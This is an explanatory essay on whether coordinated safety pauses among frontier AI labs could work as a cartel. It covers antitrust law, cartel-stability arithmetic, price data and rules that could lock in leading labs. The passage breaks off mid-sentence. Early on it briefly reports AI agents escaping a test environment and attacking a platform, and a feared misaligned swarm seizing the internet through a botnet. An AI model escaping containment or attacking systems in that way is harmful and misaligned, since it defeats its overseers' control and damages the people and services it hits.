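# AI safety pauses as cover for collusion and entry barriers

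## Why AI companies want to slow down together, and why antitrust law is involved

A pause agreement commits competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies to stop or slow some part of AI development for the sake of safety. The companies are the frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the frontier labs to slow down together. He prefers the word "pacing", which means slowing without stopping. He also asked government to let the labs coordinate by relaxing antitrust law, which stops competitors from conspiring against their customers.

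Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the industry's largest players, according to *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* from PYMNTS. Someone who believes every warning the labs give can still worry about what a handful of rivals would do once the law let them agree on how fast to compete.

### Why no lab wants to slow alone

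Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build the next generation of AI systems, which he says has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is an incident in July 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

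Any lab could slow down tomorrow, but each is reluctant to because it expects that the others would not. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an Axios article, compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two labs would both prefer a slow race to a fast one. A lab that keeps going while its rival slows takes the lead, and a lab that slows while its rival keeps going falls behind and leaves the world hardly safer. Each lab therefore does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, and both end up in the fast race that neither wanted.

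People who work in the labs describe their position in much the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, because no one could yet verify that every company was keeping to the same rules. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

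In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. In a June 2026 essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that a lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. Anthropic added that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

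That last statement, if sincere, describes a milder problem than the prisoner's dilemma. In a true dilemma, a lab gains by cheating even when it knows that everyone else has stopped, so an agreement needs penalties. A lab that prefers to stop when the others stop needs only proof that they have. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes a formal model of a two-player AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. This second situation is one of the model's four possible outcomes. In the other three, both players pause without difficulty, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Nobody has measured those quantities for the actual labs. The difference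 between a true dilemma and the milder problem still matters for antitrust, because an agreement that only lets rivals check on each other gives them less power over one another than an agreement with penalties.

### A scheme for pausing on test results

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to organise such a pause in 2023, and Felstead regards theirs as the most developed proposal of its kind. The proposal starts with evaluations, which are tests of whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems unaided. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

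A pause of this kind has conditions for starting and ending, unlike a general call to slow down. It is also commercially odd, because a bad test result at one company stops work at its competitors.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in how firmly they bind the labs. In the loosest, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so. In a firmer version, each lab contracts separately with the same outside auditor, who runs the evaluations and triggers the pauses, so the labs sign nothing with one another. In a still firmer one, the labs sign a formal agreement among themselves. In the strictest, a statute would compel developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold.

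### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei's September 12 essay covers more ground than Alaga and Schuett's scheme but leaves more details open. He set out three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

He first proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as the testing organisation METR who would have employee-like access to a lab, check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. He then proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Holland & Knight reads this as possibly including limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, as well as checkpoints, where a model that shows a certain capability must pass certain safety tests before work continues.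 The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China. The easiest agreement would ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, while a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be among the harder ones.

Only the coordination among companies runs into antitrust law, and accounts of what Amodei wanted there differ. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety conversations, with governments merely permitting the talks. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the labs discussing joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei's own wording, in a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes, is "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The step as he describes it would require permission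 for companies to agree on how fast they will all develop new products, which is a much larger permission than being allowed to talk about safety.

He wrote that regulation covering all US frontier companies would work better than private agreement, because it would also reach those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative quoted that passage in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which argued that the whole plan would favour incumbents such as Anthropic.

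The heads of rival labs answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman disagreed with Amodei on one point. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but, according to ABC News's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting.

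President Trump refused, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." On 29 September, however, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Those terms concern how each company governs itself. As reported, they set no common pace and gave the labs no antitrust waiver.

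### The turn to legislation

By the end of November Amodei had moved the weight of his proposal from agreement to law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a statute built on five principles. Diario TI, in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, gives a detailed account of them:

1. Frontier companies would assess the risks of a new model whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
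2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work.
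5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power and gives no figures for the thresholds.

The law would apply only to frontier companies, not to smaller firms. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its negligence. Critics thought the plan was too weak. In *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

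Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own plan for limiting superintelligence. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. So at the end of 2026 one leading lab was asking mainly for a statute and OpenAI, its main rival, for an industry standard, and antitrust law treats the two very differently.

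### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, since nearly all of them restrain somebody, so courts have long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. They use two tests to identify them.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements between competitors without examining their effects. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output, because judges have learned from experience that such agreements almost always hurt customers. Under the rule of reason, which governs most other agreements between competitors, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The choice of test often decides the case. A pause agreement looks like a restriction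 of output because competitors promise each other to hold back products. If a court classifies it that way and sees no other purpose in it, Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save it. The labs might still lose under the rule of reason, because courts count only benefits to competition, and Felstead doubts that judges would accept safety as one.

The choice between the two legal tests can depend on whether a restriction is an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. If two labs build a shared set of tests for dangerous capabilities and agree to keep the questions secret, a court would judge that agreement under the rule of reason, because the tests would be worthless without it. The labs might also agree to hold back their next models until the spring, but the tests would work just as well without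 that delay. Lawyers call a limit that serves no joint project a naked restraint. To avoid that label, the labs would have to show that the delay itself was necessary to real joint safety work.

An antitrust exemption removes this uncertainty by shielding specified cooperation from liability. It permits cooperation but doesn't require it, so a lab that stays out can go as fast as it likes. The strength of the protection also depends on who grants it. If federal enforcers merely promised not to sue, state attorneys general could still do so, and so could private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Only legislation could block those suits too. An American exemption also wouldn't protect labs from antitrust law abroad. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, Constantin notes, and its one soft safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability.

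### Slowing alone, by agreement and by law

Public argument often treats "slowing down AI" as one proposal, when the legal position depends on who decides.

A lab can lawfully slow down on its own, and section 1 of the Sherman Act hardly applies because the lab makes no agreement. Labs already do this, though so far only for short periods. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei concedes that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require, and that the delay is small in a race where a few months usually separate the American labs.

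Competitors that agree to slow down together may get a longer pause, but they take on legal risk. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, verification and consequences for defectors that would make a pause hold are also what a plaintiff would use to prove a conspiracy. Routing everything through a common auditor helps somewhat, though one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output. Unilateral action can also be hard to tell apart from an agreement. When one chief executive publicly matches another's pledge within hours, an observer may see two independent decisions or the start of a pact. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have already sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI.

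A law requiring every AI company to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. It would also cover companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. But Congress can harm competition as much as a cartel can if it writes rules that only established firms can meet, and the Sherman Act gives an excluded firm no remedy against an Act of Congress. An antitrust exemption is easy to mistake for regulation because Congress passes it, but it still lets the companies decide how much to slow down and when.

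Critics fear three abuses. Labs that no longer expect a rival to overtake them could charge more and improve their products more slowly. A pause could lock in the labs' ranking on the day it began, so that those behind could never catch up. The safety conditions could also cost so much to meet that challengers could not build frontier models at all.

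## How a joint slowdown could raise profits and prices

A cement cartel raises its profits by selling less cement. Frontier labs compete mainly by releasing better models, so a pause agreement would restrict a different kind of output, namely improvement in the models' capabilities. Customers could still buy as much text and code from the existing models as before, but they would go without the better model that a race would have produced. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) counts an agreed development pause among the ways labs might cooperate for safety, and restriction of output is the first antitrust problem it discusses.

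AI labs can raise their profits by slowing down together because training is expensive and much of the reward for it comes from taking rivals' customers with a better model. Those rivals then spend heavily to win the customers back. If all the labs improve equally fast, they spend the money and end up with roughly the customers they started with. If they all slowed down, they would save much of that money and lose few customers, since no competitor would have anything better to sell. They might also keep their prices up, because a model loses much of its value when a better one appears.

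### A two-lab example

Suppose two labs choose each year whether to race or slow down. The invented figures below give one lab's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab races** | 30 | 55 |
| **Lab slows** | 15 | 45 |

These figures make a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns a lab 30 instead of 15 if its rival races, and 55 instead of 45 if its rival slows, so both race and earn 30. Each would earn 45 if an agreement bound them both to slow. The extra 15 might consist of 10 saved on training and 5 from higher prices. The figures include no safety benefit, so the labs would gain just as much if the slowdown prevented no accidents.

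No court will enforce an illegal cartel, so its members have to rely on the threat of losing future profits. Suppose each lab will go back to racing for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. Whether that threat works depends on how much the labs care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives one period later. A lab that keeps to the agreement forever earns

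45 + 45δ + 45δ² + … = 45/(1 − δ).

A lab that cheats, and whose rival notices after one period, earns 55 once and 30 in every later period:

55 + 30δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as profitable when 45 ≥ 55(1 − δ) + 30δ. Rearranged, the condition is

δ ≥ (55 − 45)/(55 − 30) = 0.40.

The labs have to be more patient when cheating takes longer to detect. If the rival needs two periods to notice, the cheater collects 55 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.40, so δ must be at least about 0.63. If the rival needs four periods, δ must be at least about 0.80.

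Interest rates alone would leave most companies patient enough to keep the agreement. At 10% a year, a dollar due next year is worth $0.91 today. But AI companies may doubt that the competition will last. If a lab thinks there is an even chance each year that somebody wins the race, its discount factor falls to about 0.45, and the agreement survives if cheating is detected within one year but not if detection takes two. A larger payoff from racing alone also makes the agreement harder to sustain. If that payoff rises from 55 to 80, the minimum discount factor needed when cheating is detected after one period rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

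A lab is no longer tempted to cheat if it counts the danger of an accident against its own profit and so values racing alone at less than 45. This is the milder problem in the KU Leuven model, where a lab still needs to be able to see what its rival is doing.

### Why verification also helps a cartel

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers want to collude and asked what stops them. His answer was the difficulty of detecting cheating. A member who can break the agreement secretly earns more than one who keeps it, so every cartel has to catch cheats. If it catches them slowly or only sometimes, it must set prices barely above the competitive level or limit the agreement to areas where enforcement works.

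Most cartels have to infer cheating from indirect signs, such as customers switching to a rival, but customers also switch for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a gambler who expected to lose 15 of 50 rounds of dice, loses 20, and has to decide whether the die is loaded. A lab in a pause agreement would face the same problem whenever a rival released a surprisingly good model. The rival might have trained in secret, or its researchers might have found a better method within the limits. If the lab wrongly concluded that the rival had cheated, it would restart the race.

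According to Stigler, the ideal way to enforce a cartel agreement is to fix each seller's market share, inspect its output and compensate members for any departure from their quotas. He noted that legal cartels used this method widely. Illegal cartels have more trouble with it, because output records and payments between members give investigators evidence. Some have still tried it, and at least one hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports.

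Pause agreements call for much the same inspection. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for the "verifiability" of any pacing commitment. If evaluators could assure each lab that its rivals were not training in secret, labs would notice cheating sooner, which in the example can sustain an agreement that would otherwise collapse. The same verification would therefore also stabilize a cartel. An antitrust exemption would add to this effect, since labs allowed to coordinate would no longer need to worry about leaving records. So far, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, labs have let evaluators in but given them less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

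Stigler's theory also suggests that five labs would find it harder than two to keep prices up together, because the total gain from secret price cuts grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals a seller can take business from. And an inspector who watches training runs learns nothing about discounts. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one when 100 customers get them. Sellers can therefore cheat more safely with a few large buyers than with many small ones. Even if the labs kept prices up, a bank negotiating a large contract could probably still get them to undercut each other, while a small developer would pay the list price.

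### When a profitable pause is still worth having

A slowdown can enrich the labs and still benefit everyone else. Suppose that in the example users lose $50 billion a year, $10 billion from higher prices and $40 billion from waiting for better models. The labs together gain $30 billion, so society loses $20 billion a year before counting any effect on safety. If the slowdown also lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it avoids $100 billion a year in expected harm, and users gain more than they lose. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it avoids $10 billion, and the public would be better off without it.

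These figures are also invented, and people know least about the one that matters most. Amodei says that the botnet he fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion, a slowdown would have to cut the yearly chance of such an attack by about 17 percentage points for users to break even. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI improves, which would make a pause easier to justify.

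Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He offers this as a reason for labs to take part, but a cartel offers its members the same thing. A lab can sincerely want safety and also welcome the profit, so showing that a pause would be profitable does not establish why a lab asks for one.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a little market power can encourage innovation, as patents do, because a company that expects to earn something from an invention will invest more in it. This possible benefit of extra profits seems hard to apply to a pause, because labs would earn them while holding inventions back, whereas a patent rewards a company for having invented something.

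### Competition that moves elsewhere

The example has so far assumed that labs which stop racing on capability carry on as before in everything else, but they may not. Economists call it semi-collusion when firms agree on one aspect of their business and compete on the others. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) surveys the research and includes examples from coal and cement. German coal producers formed a legal cartel in 1919 that fixed total production and gave each member a quota in proportion to its capacity. The members raced to build capacity to win larger quotas, until the industry could produce about 25% more than it had ever needed in the boom. Norway's three cement producers had run a price cartel since 1927 and also shared out the market by capacity, and they too raced to build more. By the early 1960s they were so unhappy with the result that they were considering a merger.

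Fershtman and Gandal (1994) argued in *Disadvantageous semicollusion* that such firms can end up worse off than if they had never colluded, because they lose the gain by competing on whatever the agreement leaves open. AI labs could compete through lower prices, faster service, free usage or larger sales teams. In the example, a price war that cost each lab more than 15 billion a year would leave both poorer than the race did. A slowdown might even start a price war, because if two models stay about equally good for a year, customers have little reason besides price to choose between them.

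This is a good reason not to assume that a pause would be profitable. But the German and Norwegian producers agreed on prices or production and competed on capacity, whereas labs in a pause would agree on development and compete on price. Steen and Sørgard find it much less obvious that this second kind of agreement makes competition tougher elsewhere. Economists have worried instead that it could lead firms to agree on prices too. That worry seems reasonable for the labs, because a pause would bring them into regular contact, give them a way to check on each other and make their products more alike, all of which make it easier to settle on a common price.

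A closer comparison is the United States' 1970 ban on television advertising for cigarettes. One analysis that Steen and Sørgard cite found that manufacturers' profits rose after the ban, possibly because they had been spending large sums to take smokers from one another and could now all stop at once. The theory gives no general rule about who gains. *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion* (Brod and Shivakumar, 1999) studies firms that compete in research and then collude on production, where each firm's discoveries partly leak to the others. It finds that producers and consumers could both gain or both lose, depending on the conditions.

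Companies outside the agreement would also limit what the labs could charge. Goldstein and Salib argue that anyone can cheaply match the best model about six months later, so each advance quickly becomes a cheap commodity. If they are right, two labs that paused for a year would soon face competitors with equally good models and lower costs. Recent data support this argument less strongly than earlier data did. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, revised its overall index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, which others can download and run, widened from 3 points to 12, though some of the increase may come from the change of tests.

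### Where the freed computing power goes

Labs use similar chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A slowdown in training would free some of those chips, and the effect on prices would depend on what the labs do with them.

A lab might use half its chips for training and half for serving customers. If it cut training and moved a fifth of all its chips to serving, its serving capacity would rise by 40%. The lab has already paid for the chips, so it would rather sell the extra capacity at a low price than leave it idle. If customers spent the same total amount at any price, the price would have to fall by about 29% to fill that capacity. Instead of cutting prices, the lab could offer faster answers or higher usage limits.

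The same lab could also order fewer chips for next year, or give up those it rents. Customers would then get no extra capacity, and prices could rise as demand grew. Or the lab could move the chips to safety research, as a sincere pause would require, which would also leave customers with no extra capacity. An agreement that covered only training would leave each lab free to choose among these options. One that also covered computing capacity would worry an antitrust lawyer much more, because it would limit how much the labs could sell.

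A slowdown could also keep prices high by delaying more efficient models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, for example, the cost of an average task on Artificial Analysis's index fell from $6.24 with the previous Astra to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). A 20% cut in OpenAI's main prices would by itself have lowered the cost to about $4.99. The rest of the drop presumably came from shorter outputs and a 60% cut in the price of cached input (text the system has already processed). Had OpenAI delayed the model, customers would have missed that saving even if no price had gone up.

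### The market since 12 September 2026

If the labs had taken Amodei's first essay as a signal to stop competing, we would expect fewer releases, steadier prices and fewer changes in the rankings. Up to early December, there was little sign of any of these in the market.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later.

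The models also improved quickly. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Mynavi News reports that by 17 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65. Google's new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had passed the old Astra with 60, and OpenAI had responded with 62.

The leader varies by ranking. On Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Carbon went straight to the top of the overall list in mid-November, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic led in front-end coding, which covers the parts of websites and apps that users see, and Meta's Muse Wonder was third overall. This resembles the market that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, described in March, long before the pacing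 essays. He counted at least five frontier labs and said that every week one lab's model leapfrogged another's on some benchmark, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

Prices fell at the top of the market. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its rates with Fable 5.2 from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Labs charge by the token, a short piece of text. *Claude Fable 5.2 julkaistiin* (Dawn.fi, 2026) interprets the cut as a reply to OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra still cost $10 and $50. Eight days later, OpenAI matched Anthropic's new rates with GPT-6.2 Astra. It also advertised that the model had beaten Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*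 (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that OpenAI ran the two models at different settings and that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

A critic could point to how often the labs' prices are identical. These are list prices from late November, as IT之家 gives them:

| Input / output price per million tokens | Models |
|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |
| $4 / $20 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), Muse Wonder (Meta) |
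| $2 / $10 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon (Google), Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |
| $1.50 / $7.50 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) |

Identical prices by themselves are weak evidence of collusion, because competitors match each other's cuts just as cartel members do. Stigler's theory gives some reason for concern, because public list prices let each lab spot a rival's cut on the day it happens, and a lab that expects rivals to match within eight days has less to gain from cutting. Even so, Anthropic cut its prices, and Google went lower still with Neon, which finished third in Arena's overall ranking and costs less than a fifth as much per token as Fable 5.2. It is hard to see why companies that had agreed to keep prices up would do this.

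Planned training spending is harder to track. Anthropic is the only lab known to have delayed a major training run for the sake of pacing, and it has given dates for the delay but no budget. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January and kept smaller research projects going. It will wait longer if its security and safety measures are not ready by then. Such a delay pushes spending into the next year but does not necessarily reduce it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens it has already moved, which looks more like a lasting cost.

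Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when the training starts. That is a fair criticism of the delay as a safety measure, but rivals cannot check the delay either, which makes it a poor basis for a cartel. The post also reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. In the two-lab example, that is the position of the lab that slows alone and earns 15.

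Its shares nevertheless rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. This fits the example if investors expected the other labs to slow down too. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about pacing.

Eleven weeks of releases and list prices are enough to reject the claim that the leading labs had already stopped competing by the end of November, but not to predict what they would do under a binding agreement with an antitrust exemption, because no such agreement has existed. Models that came out in the autumn also reflect decisions the labs made months earlier, so a slowdown that began in September might not show in releases until well into 2027. List prices leave out the private discounts that large customers negotiate, and they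 don't include the labs' costs. A lab whose serving costs fell by 40% while its prices fell by 20% would keep a larger share of each dollar of sales as profit.

If the labs reach an agreement, an enforcer could compare the autumn's figures with later ones. The most informative figure would be customers' cost per task. If it stopped falling while the labs' own costs kept falling, customers would be paying more because of the pause.

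## How a pause could lock in the leaders and keep challengers out

High prices attract newcomers, and a cartel that can't keep them out seldom lasts. So whether a pause could keep prices high depends partly on how it affects the labs behind the leaders. Some kinds of pause would preserve the labs' current ranking, while others would slow the leader just as much but let followers catch up.

### Speed limits and ceilings

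Suppose AI capability could be measured on a single scale. The leading lab is at 100 and gains 10 points a month. A follower is at 60 and gains 15, perhaps because copying a known method is easier than finding a new one. The 40-point gap shrinks by 5 points a month, so the follower catches up after eight months.

A speed limit caps how fast capability may grow, and a ceiling caps the level it may reach. The table compares them.

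| Rule | Leader after 4 months | Follower after 4 months | When they draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 140 | 120 | Month 8 |
| Speed limit of 5 a month for both | 120 | 80 | Never |
| Speed limit of 5 a month for the leader only | 120 | 120 | Month 4 |
| Ceiling of 120 for both | 120 | 120 | Month 4 |

All three pauses leave the leader at 120 after four months, so they hold back the world's most capable model equally. But the common speed limit preserves the 40-point gap for as long as the limit lasts. Under it, the follower would need eight months to reach the leader's present level, compared with less than three without a pause. A complete halt is a speed limit of zero, so it also preserves the gap.

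The leader can give an honest safety reason for preferring the common speed limit. Under the other two rules, two labs instead of one have a model at 120 after four months, and either could have an accident. This makes motives hard to judge, because the rule that best protects the leader's position may also keep dangerous capabilities in fewer hands.

A ceiling also has a drawback for the follower, which can catch up with the leader but can't overtake it. Without a pause, the follower would have taken the lead in the ninth month. Investors who backed it because it had a chance to win might not keep funding it if the best it can do is tie.

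### Whom the 60-to-90-day wait would bind

Amodei proposes that developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, which would limit the pace of development. The effect on competition depends on which models trigger the wait.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the proposal as covering a "significantly more capable frontier model". That wording doesn't specify what the new model must be more capable than. If the comparison is with the best model anywhere, a lab that pushes the frontier forward has to wait but one that is catching up does not, which resembles the limit on the leader alone. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, every frontier lab has to wait each time it makes a large advance, which resembles the common speed limit.

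Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A law with the same wording would not apply to a trailing developer until it took the lead.

The wait would probably delay the next model by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the older model. Say they work twice as fast with the newest model as with the one before it. In a 90-day wait they would do the work that takes 45 days with the newest model, so the next model would arrive 45 days late. A 60-day wait would delay it by 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 7.

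Assuming a doubling is probably too generous. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. That gain built up over several models, so one new model presumably adds less.

American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, so even a 45-day delay matters. If only the leader had to wait 45 days with each new model, a follower 90 days behind would catch up after two generations, or about 15 months. If both had to wait, the follower would still be 90 days behind.

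In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested a much stricter limit on the leader. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but he argued that anyone who does should prefer this rule, because it would stop the frontier from advancing without adding to the leader's power. He overstates how well the rule would stop the frontier, because another lab could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would also give labs a reason to avoid first place, for example by holding back their best test results.

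The proposed law would bind only American labs, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a wait that applied to every American lab would leave Chinese labs free to continue. Amodei's plan could therefore keep the American labs in their present order while helping Chinese challengers catch up.

### A ceiling from OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He did not specify an initial limit or a starting date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

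Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's published figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

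If the labs set the minimum at 0.70, a lab now at 0.80 could catch up with OpenAI at the limit, much as the follower does at the ceiling of 120. But Pachocki concedes in his post that models can become more capable by reasoning step by step, without a fall in perplexity. Labs at the limit could still compete that way, and those with the most computing power for long reasoning might pull ahead again.

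The capability thresholds in Amodei's plan in effect let a lab build more capable models as its safety improves. This rightly rewards labs for investing in safety, but it also favours a lab that can move a hundred engineers into safety work over one that employs a hundred people in all. The larger lab might go on to build more capable models while the smaller one waited for permission.

### Raising rivals' costs

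Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the general theory of this kind of advantage in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that raises a competitor's costs may profit at once, even if the competitor stays in business. The competitor has to charge more or sell less, which lets the firm raise its own price or take more of the customers. Cutting prices to drive a competitor out, by contrast, loses money immediately, and the firm may never earn it back.

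A leading firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a new monitoring rule costs a large lab $1 a month per customer and a small lab $4, because the large lab has already built most of the system. If the small lab's costs determine the market price and that lab passes on the whole increase, the price rises by $4. The large lab then earns $3 more a month from each customer, so a firm that asks for costly regulation of itself isn't necessarily making a sacrifice.

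A fixed yearly cost works differently. A lab already in the market pays it however much it sells, so the cost gives it little reason to change its prices. But someone deciding whether to start a lab has to expect enough sales to cover it. Take a compliance bill of $50 million a year for testing, security, reports and embedded evaluators:

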